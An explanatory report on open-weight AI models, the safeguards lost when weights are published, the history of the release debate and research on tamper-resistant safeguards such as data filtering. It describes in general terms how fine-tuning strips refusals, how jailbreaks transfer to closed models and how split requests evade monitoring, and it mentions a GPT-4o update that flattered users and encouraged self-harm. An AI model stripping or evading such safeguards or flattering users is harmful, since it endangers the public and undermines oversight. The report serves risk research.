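# Open-Weight AI Models, Dangerous Capabilities and the Needs of Defenders

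## What open weights are and which safeguards end when they are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer of a closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, keeps the weights on its own computers and offers the model as a service through a website, an app or a programming interface. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, among them GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, as Hedlin noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

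AI models can now find flaws in software and answer hard questions in biology, which helps attackers as well as defenders. The leading developers therefore add safeguards against misuse to their closed models. Most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the computers on which the model runs. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much the safeguards can achieve once open-weight models have similar abilities. They also disagree about the main alternative, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether, because the people who defend computer networks and public health often need the same knowledge.

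### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each unit passes signals to units in the next layer, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage.

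Fine-tuning is further training, after pre-training, on a smaller set of data. The developer supplies examples of good answers, or rewards the outputs that human raters prefer and penalises the rest. This teaches the model to hold a conversation and to decline certain requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that pre-training set, at a small fraction of the cost, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

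OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick, and it runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller needs a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 240 years on one chip, but anyone can download the trained model for free.

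Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and skill, so the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They add that such a group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which people with far fewer resources can then download.

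### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Openness comes in degrees. Some developers let no outsiders use a model. Others offer it through an app, let programmers send it requests from their own software, or let customers fine-tune a copy that stays on the developer's servers. All of these models count as closed because the weights stay with the developer.

News reports often call open-weight models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, defines open-source AI as requiring the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Most well-known downloadable models do not meet this definition.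 Meta's Llama models, for instance, come without training code and under a restrictive licence. A person who downloads one can change it but cannot retrace how Meta made it or check what data it was trained on.

The distinction between a model and a system matters more for safeguards. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access, content filters and other software. A developer that publishes weights publishes only the model, so the other parts, including the content filters, are missing unless somebody rebuilds them.

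### What publication does to each safeguard

A closed service applies several safeguards in turn to each request. The first is **refusal training**, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so it is the only one of these safeguards that comes with the download. But refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of examples can undo it. Users sometimes undo it by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data for an unrelated purpose. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, counted thousands of published text models that people had fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

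**Filters on requests and answers** are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that run beside the main one and block what looks dangerous. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worthwhile because honest businesses will want them. But a person who runs the model privately can leave the filters off. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that companies building on the model may have to recreate the protections that OpenAI's own products include.

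**Monitoring** means looking for patterns that no single request reveals, such as a user splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. It requires traffic to pass through the developer's servers. With a downloaded model, the traffic stays on the user's machine, so the developer cannot see abuse or trace its source. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still monitor them, and developers can examine altered versions on public sites or abuse of comparable closed models. Developers can also embed identifying marks in a model, though users may destroy the marks by modifying the model.

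A developer can **ban** users whom its monitoring flags. Anthropic's automated systems screen requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and the company can close the account, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. People who run a downloaded model need no account with its developer, so the developer has none to close. A hosting company may expel a customer, but the customer can take the same weights elsewhere.

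The remaining two safeguards operate after something has gone wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not roll back. For an open-weight model, **later repair** is limited to publishing a better version. Careful users will install it, but someone who wants the flaw will keep the old one.

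The most drastic example of **withdrawal** came in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to a company statement quoted by Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell customers' nationalities apart at that scale, as UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* explains. It began restoring access on July 1 with new safety measures, which is also an example of repair. No such order could have recalled an open-weight model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them and pass them on.

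The safeguards of closed services can also be bypassed. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Closed developers can, however, respond to each success. OpenAI wrote that after releasing gpt-oss it would not be able to add protections or revoke access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this loss of control as permanent.

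### What open weights offer

People want open-weight models for the same features that make these safeguards ineffective. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines without sending patient records or customer files to an outside company. Developers can adapt one to a language with few speakers, or to legal drafting or medical notes, which a large company may consider too small a market.

Independent researchers rely on open weights. Some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights, which a programming interface does not give. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 let researchers outside the big companies do safety research on a system close to the frontier. Security testers also benefit because they can attack an open-weight model with the same tools that a real adversary would use. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models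 itself, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that every model carries the assumptions of the people who trained it, and that open weights let others inspect and revise those assumptions. It grants in the same essay that bad actors can use what it publishes and that no release can be undone.

Cost matters more in daily use. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. AISI's figures show a similar gap in security work. On test tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

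Finally, nobody can take an open-weight model away from its users. A supplier can change or retire a closed model, or lose permission to provide it, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026. The model was unavailable for almost three weeks, and companies that had built on it had no say. One benefit Tse and colleagues list is that defenders can run open-weight models on their own infrastructure when they search for flaws or respond to a break-in, without relying on a few closed providers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom *Media Monitor* cites, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

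The dispute over whether these benefits outweigh the risks is about models capable enough to be dangerous. For less capable models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

### Refusal, restriction and absence

Developers have three ways to keep a model from helping with an attack, for example when someone asks how to break into a server through a particular flaw. The differences between them largely determine what happens after the model's weights are published.

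1. **The model refuses.** It has the knowledge and declines to share it.
2. **Access is restricted.** The model would answer, but the developer decides who may ask. Filters, monitoring and bans belong here, and so does trusted access, under which vetted users such as security teams get a more capable or less restricted model than the public.
3. **The knowledge is absent.** The model cannot give a useful answer to anyone, because it never learned the material.

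Restriction ends when the weights are published, and refusal lasts only until somebody removes it. Absence is the most durable of the three safeguards, because removing a model's refusals does not supply knowledge the model lacks. Developers create absence mainly through data filtering, which means leaving chosen material out of the training data. They have also tried unlearning, which is training meant to delete knowledge a model already has. Unlearning has tended to hide knowledge instead of erasing it, so an "unlearned" model can behave much like one that merely refuses.

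Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model also has limits. A determined user can train the missing knowledge back in, given the data and the money, or can include a textbook with the question. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when the researchers gave it a document containing the answers.

The other limit of keeping knowledge out of a model is that defenders lose access to it too. With refusal and restriction, a developer can distinguish between users, at least roughly, for example by switching off refusals for a hospital's security team and leaving them on for everybody else. If knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both attack and defence, a model without it cannot help either the engineer who wants to close a flaw or the intruder who wants to exploit it. Casper and colleagues say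 that filtering may be unable to separate offensive hacking from defensive security, but they leave the question open.

### The containment argument

If publishing a model's weights ends most of its safeguards, the safeguards on closed models can keep a capability from users only until an open-weight model has it. AISI reasons similarly when it describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. The full argument has four premises.

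1. Within months of a closed model reaching a dangerous ability, an open-weight model reaches it too.
2. The safeguards on the open-weight model do not hold.
3. Someone uses the model to do serious harm.
4. The targets are not ready when that happens.

The conclusion is that safeguards at the leading developers buy time and no more.

The first premise depends partly on the gap in cyber ability, which AISI put at four to seven months in July 2026. Whatever the length of the gap, the premise also assumes that some developer will choose to publish a model that has caught up. The second premise is strongest for refusal and restriction. It would not apply to a developer that had kept the relevant knowledge out of its model, provided that the knowledge stayed out.

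The third premise requires only one capable attacker, and people have already misused open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and they also mention text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Carrying out a large cyberattack or making a biological weapon is much harder than either. Moreover, the relevant risk is the marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it.

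The fourth premise is about how fast hospitals, software companies and governments can act. Defenders who get the best closed models first have months to find and repair flaws before an open-weight model offers the same ability to everyone. The argument implies that this head start is temporary and that its value depends on how defenders use it.

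## The first arguments over publishing weights, 2019 to 2024

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights and published only a much smaller version, citing the danger of malicious use in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). AI researchers had a strong tradition of sharing their work, and the decision started a dispute about open weights that continues today.

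### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes in 2019: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The gaps between releases gave the company time to look for misuse of each version before publishing the next, larger one, which tended to write better. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists what OpenAI feared: fake news, emails impersonating real people, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI staff monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. The company also partnered with four research institutions, which studied misuse by extremists, bias, the detection of machine-written text and people's susceptibility to it.

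The monitoring found discussion of misuse but hardly any attempts at it. The people discussing it understood little about the technology, and their interest faded after the first press coverage. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments and skilled criminal groups were doing.

Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University trained and published their own version of GPT-2, partly to prove that outsiders could. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated the model but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated groups could reproduce the results. By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

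The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to hold the model back, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI found no serious misuse, which suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous but does not show whether a delay would help with a model that was. The episode is better evidence of how long withholding can last, which in this case was until two students could afford to train the same model in 2019.

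### Two leaks and Meta's open releases

A staged release also requires the developer to keep the remaining weights secret. In August 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

In early 2023 Meta restricted access to its language model LLaMA by giving the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. A week later the weights were on the public internet (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, 2023). Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be frequent, because a model's weights usually fit in a file of under 256 gigabytes that people can share without leaving a trace. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive,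 Mark Zuckerberg, to express concern about the company's release strategy.

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for general download. The licence allowed commercial use except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta became the most prominent corporate advocate of open weights, and it released Llama 3 in 2024.

### When publishing knowledge helps attackers

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI described its policy as "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics answered that secrecy is a weak defence and that defenders need to study attacks. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he argued that the danger of such models was a reason for openness. In *The Offense-Defense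 Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether the comparison with software flaws holds.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" compares how much publication helps attackers and defenders. In its framework, publication adds little for attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway or who cannot use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Defenders gain if a fix exists, if publication prompts more people to work on one, and if the fix can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

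By these standards, publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers have a good chance of finding a flaw on their own. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

Other threats have no quick fix. Research on how to make a new virus may help an attacker long before anyone has a vaccine. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb, but it does not help other countries build better bomb shelters.

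Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively placed much AI research nearer to these cases than to software flaws, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch cannot change that habit. Software that detects synthetic content may help, but attackers can use a published detector to select the fakes it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, so publication in those cases could still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic value.

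A published model that finds software flaws combines features of both groups. Programmers can patch each flaw it finds. But responsible disclosure warns one software maker of one flaw in advance, whereas such a model lets attackers search many programs at once before their makers have any warning. The outcome depends on whether defenders find and patch the flaws faster than attackers can use them.

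### The case for restricting the most capable models

Seger and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They were concerned with models that match or exceed people across a broad range of mental tasks, and with extreme harms such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. They accepted that open publication had so far done more good than harm, and that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks.

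In their view, open weights favour attackers more than open software does. An attacker can remove a model's safeguards and train it in new abilities, while defenders understand too little about how models work to repair them reliably. Publishing one model can help attackers get around the safeguards on others. Researchers used open-weight models to develop a method that also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

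Cost also does little to stop attackers. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, but that using it to answer a 750-word prompt cost at most 6 cents. An attacker may need only a few such answers to find one critical flaw.

They argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, though imperfectly. A company can give vetted researchers and auditors deeper access, pay outsiders who report problems, and release a model in stages. They wanted governments to enforce safety measures through licensing, liability or fines when the stakes are high enough. Restrictions on release need not be permanent, because a model may become safe to publish once society has better defences.

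Seger and colleagues based this case on a forecast, citing a 2023 warning from Anthropic that AI probably gave little help with misusing biology but could give significant help within two to three years. They advised developers to prepare as if the next generation of models might be dangerous. A restriction could also last longer than it had with GPT-2, because the computing needed to train a leading model now cost $10 million to $100 million, far more than two students could afford. A withheld ability would therefore stay out of public hands until another well-funded developer published a comparable model.

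### The demand for evidence of marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that most warnings of this kind did not compare the models with existing technology. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, for example, but so can the internet. The group of 25, which included staff of Meta and the hosting site Hugging Face, wanted studies to show the marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. They proposed six steps for assessing it and applied them to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for flaws.

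1. **Identify the threat.** An analyst should say who would attack, how, and with what resources. In the example, the attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they use a model to look for flaws they can exploit.
2. **Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.** Attackers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed unexpected inputs to software until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also have a natural advantage, since they need one flaw and defenders must deal with all of them.
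3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations build their security in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything. They also run search tools on their own software and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In February 2024 the authors knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open-weight model for this purpose. When they gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a known flaw, both models found it. A closed service would not necessarily stop the attacker either, because a request to find flaws looks much the same from an engineer as from an intruder.
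5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** They can use language models to make fuzzers cover more code, to explain malicious files and to watch for attacks in progress. They also have better access to their own systems than an intruder has.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them. It also assumes that better models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

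Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this example was low. Following the same steps, they found a much higher marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users of open image models had easily bypassed the developers' filters and fine-tuned the models to depict particular people. There were real victims, and good defences were hard to find.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against their framework and judged six incomplete. Seger and colleagues, for instance, discussed cyberattacks without clearly identifying the attackers or comparing open models with closed models or information on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

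Their low cyber estimate from 2024 depends on the assumptions in step six, made when Llama 2 could recognise a flaw in a short function that somebody had already selected. Models have become far better at finding flaws since then, so the estimate does not apply to today's models. The framework also has no method for weighing risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

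### What NTIA concluded in July 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It draws largely on 332 public comments and on meetings with experts, and also on published research.

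NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. It stated that no existing model, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the information already on the internet, and that producing the material might be a greater obstacle than learning how. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought that open models might help attackers most in the near term with deceptive messages such as phishing emails.

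A risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that developers have already published.

NTIA recognised that evidence that a model should have stayed closed might come only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. It therefore recommended that the government monitor risks by testing closed models for early signs of what open-weight models would soon do, and set thresholds for action in advance. The government would also measure the capability gap, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

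A model's size was an unreliable measure of its capabilities. Biden's order covered models with at least tens of billions of weights, but within a year of Llama 2's release, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights outperformed the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests.

### The moving baseline and the price of caution

When each new model is compared only with those already published, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose every new open-weight model makes a certain attack 10% easier than the one before, and a government would intervene if a single release made it 25% easier. No release reaches that limit, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as easy as at the start. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little. Shevlane and Dafoe had anticipated this excuse. They advised researchers to disregard the likelihood that someone else would soon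 publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The moving baseline is the right one, though, when a government is deciding whether to ban a particular model, because a ban would achieve little if everyone already had an equivalent. A fixed baseline, such as a world without open-weight models, measures the total risk that open publication has created. Kapoor and colleagues use this baseline when they describe existing risks and defences. NTIA used a moving baseline, but warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

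Developers also make such comparisons when they decide what to release. OpenAI approved gpt-oss in part because it was less capable than the best closed models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary that opposes restriction. Its author argues that keeping the most capable models closed would leave users dependent on a few companies. As evidence of how much developers adapt open models, the author cites the 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen that they had shared by August 2025. The author considers the benefits of restriction less certain because they rest on forecasts that experts dispute, and would therefore allow open publication by default and demand strong evidence for any exception, but would accept mandatory outside testing before release.

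The drawbacks of restriction are more certain than its benefits, but their size is not well known. Kapoor and colleagues noted that hardly anyone had measured the economic benefits of open models. The AI Frontiers article relied on a judgement that the best models of mid-2025 gave attackers only negligible advantages.

A February 2026 essay, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, raises the opposite worry. It points out that most of the defences Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes assume that attackers do not have the weights, although open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had told the author that much stronger closed systems would probably detect and stop anyone who misused an older open model. The author doubts that the closed models' lead is long enough,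 and objects that such protection would require global surveillance. The essay does not call for regulating open models today, but favours using the remaining time to look for alternatives.

The same essay cites tests in which closed models outperformed virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. So the forecast that Seger and colleagues relied on has held up fairly well on ability. But Kapoor and colleagues asked for evidence that a person with the model could carry out an attack that was previously beyond them, and a test score does not show that.

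However, a government that insists on evidence of actual harm will usually get it too late to keep the weights private. Tests of closed models can provide evidence earlier if they include a proper comparison. Tse and colleagues reported in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models. They add that one comparison at release is not enough because users can keep changing the model, and recommend that developers define in advance which changes should trigger a new one.

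## Attempts to make safeguards survive publication, 2023 to 2026

A developer that publishes a model's weights can rely only on safeguards that are part of the model. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers tested several kinds by training protected models further and checking whether the dangerous ability came back. Refusal training and unlearning failed quickly. Filtering the training data lasted much longer, but results vary between types of model, and even the best filtering may not stop an attacker who has a little money and the right data.

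### Why refusals and unlearning come undone

Researchers often measure a safeguard's durability by how many steps of further training it survives. In each step, an algorithm processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers have consistently undone the best refusal training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Some newer methods simulate tampering while the developer is still training the model, so that the safeguard adapts to it. Their inventors often report that these methods withstand thousands of examples or more, but the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Methods that held out longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about this research, Casper told colleagues that it was hard to overstate how limited the progress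 had been.

These methods fail because they leave most of the knowledge from pre-training in the weights. Jain and colleagues (2023) described the result as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that are still there, in a passage that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes at the start. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper, which takes far less training than teaching the model the subject.

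An experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues protected some models with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal signals when a harmful topic comes up. When they then trained these models further on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology, the protection against questions about biological threats soon stopped working. The models could not have learned the answers from that text, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

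Claims about durability are hard to compare because each research team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt at a common standard. It applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

By March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported attacking it in this way before release. That model was gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that attackers could remove the model's refusals. They asked how capable a skilled attacker could make it in biology and hacking, and whether those capabilities would exceed what other models already offered.

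Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests as released, but a determined attacker will use a modified one. The OpenAI team therefore simulated an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Using the company's own training methods, the team produced a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. It also trained versions to be as good as possible at hacking exercises and, with the help of a web browser, at biology. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

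The team compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To estimate the marginal risk, the team also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which an attacker could already download.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one, where it was a point ahead. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal, and gpt-oss was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology. But on most of the tests, some existing open-weight model did about as well as the version meant for release when that version had no browser. Even the retrained version was worse than human experts at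 finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Further training made little difference to hacking ability. The original gpt-oss had never refused the exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. No version did better than o3. Every model failed without hints on the cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out a long sequence of steps.

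Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology, but that the marginal risk of publishing it was small. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The team did not retrain the rival models, so it probably underestimated them and overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. However, it may also have underestimated the risk, because it had little training data for the most dangerous skills, gave the model only simple tools, and mostly used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

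A test like this supports publication only while the model is weak enough. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had already chosen, as a precaution, to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued, and that developers would then need new safeguards. They also wanted developers to consider total as well as marginal risk, because of the moving baseline that NTIA and others had discussed a year earlier.

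In a discouraging result for filtering, the same paper found that cutting several biology datasets roughly in half made no substantial difference to how well gpt-oss did on biology tests. OpenAI had made this cut in addition to removing hazardous material from the training data with an existing filter. It had not made the cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two models did about equally well on the tests once the team removed their refusals.

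### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

O'Brien and colleagues at AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI filtered far more thoroughly, because they wanted a model that had never learned about biological threats. Their experiments used knowledge related to such threats but fairly harmless in itself, such as general facts about virology and laboratory techniques.

The filter has two stages. A simple program first searches every document for words on a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on sensitive topics. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these words to need further checking and go straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then checks the rest and discards those it rates as too close to the sensitive topics. Because the word search takes little computing and the classifier runs on so few documents, filtering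 added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It trained one on the unfiltered data. For the most heavily filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total. For another, it used the classifier in the last part of training, which kept more ordinary science in the data.

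The standard multiple-choice test of this kind of knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version, in which the model had to assess each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or subjects other than biology.

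The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Training on unrelated text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not bring the knowledge back.

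O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats instead of just leaving it ignorant. This worked no better than filtering and often raised the model's test scores. They suspect the invented texts made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, their models resisted attacks no more reliably, and sometimes less reliably. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model doesn't need precise information to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. Scientific facts, however, come from a small share of the documents, which a developer can find and leave out.

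### What a filtered model can still do

The main limit of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions with the abstracts of the biology papers that answered them, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination the team tested held up against an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

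How much this helps an attacker is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model. But a model might explain the document or combine it with others. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and expect that models with expert knowledge may likewise use a search engine better than filtered models. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

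O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They think data may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker might need experts to assemble a dangerous equivalent, though nobody knows how good that dataset would have to be.

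*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that when the classifier used for filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is strict enough to catch 98% of the documents on sensitive topics, only 44% of the documents it flags belong to those topics. More than half of what the filter removes is therefore ordinary text, some of it useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. A looser setting would keep more of this text but let more dangerous material through.

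Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this problem by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document. At any given level of removal, their models kept more of the abilities they wanted to preserve. Filtering also worked better in larger models. But Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument because it still selects text by its subject rather than by whether it would help someone do something dangerous.

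### Models of genes and proteins

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. A genome model learns to predict DNA, and a protein model learns to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Scientists use these models in basic research and drug development, for example to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The same ability might one day help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers typically publish the weights, and their main safeguard has been filtering the training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

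In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) developed BioRiskEval, a set of tests for whether such gaps last. They trained Evo 2 on viruses related to a species but not on the species itself, then measured how well it predicted the missing sequences. After 50 steps of training on other species of the same genus, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model predicted the missing species about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had already seen.

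Making up for the absence of a whole genus was much harder. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps of training on other genera reduced the model's uncertainty by about 20%, but the model still performed worse than it did on harmless sequences. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

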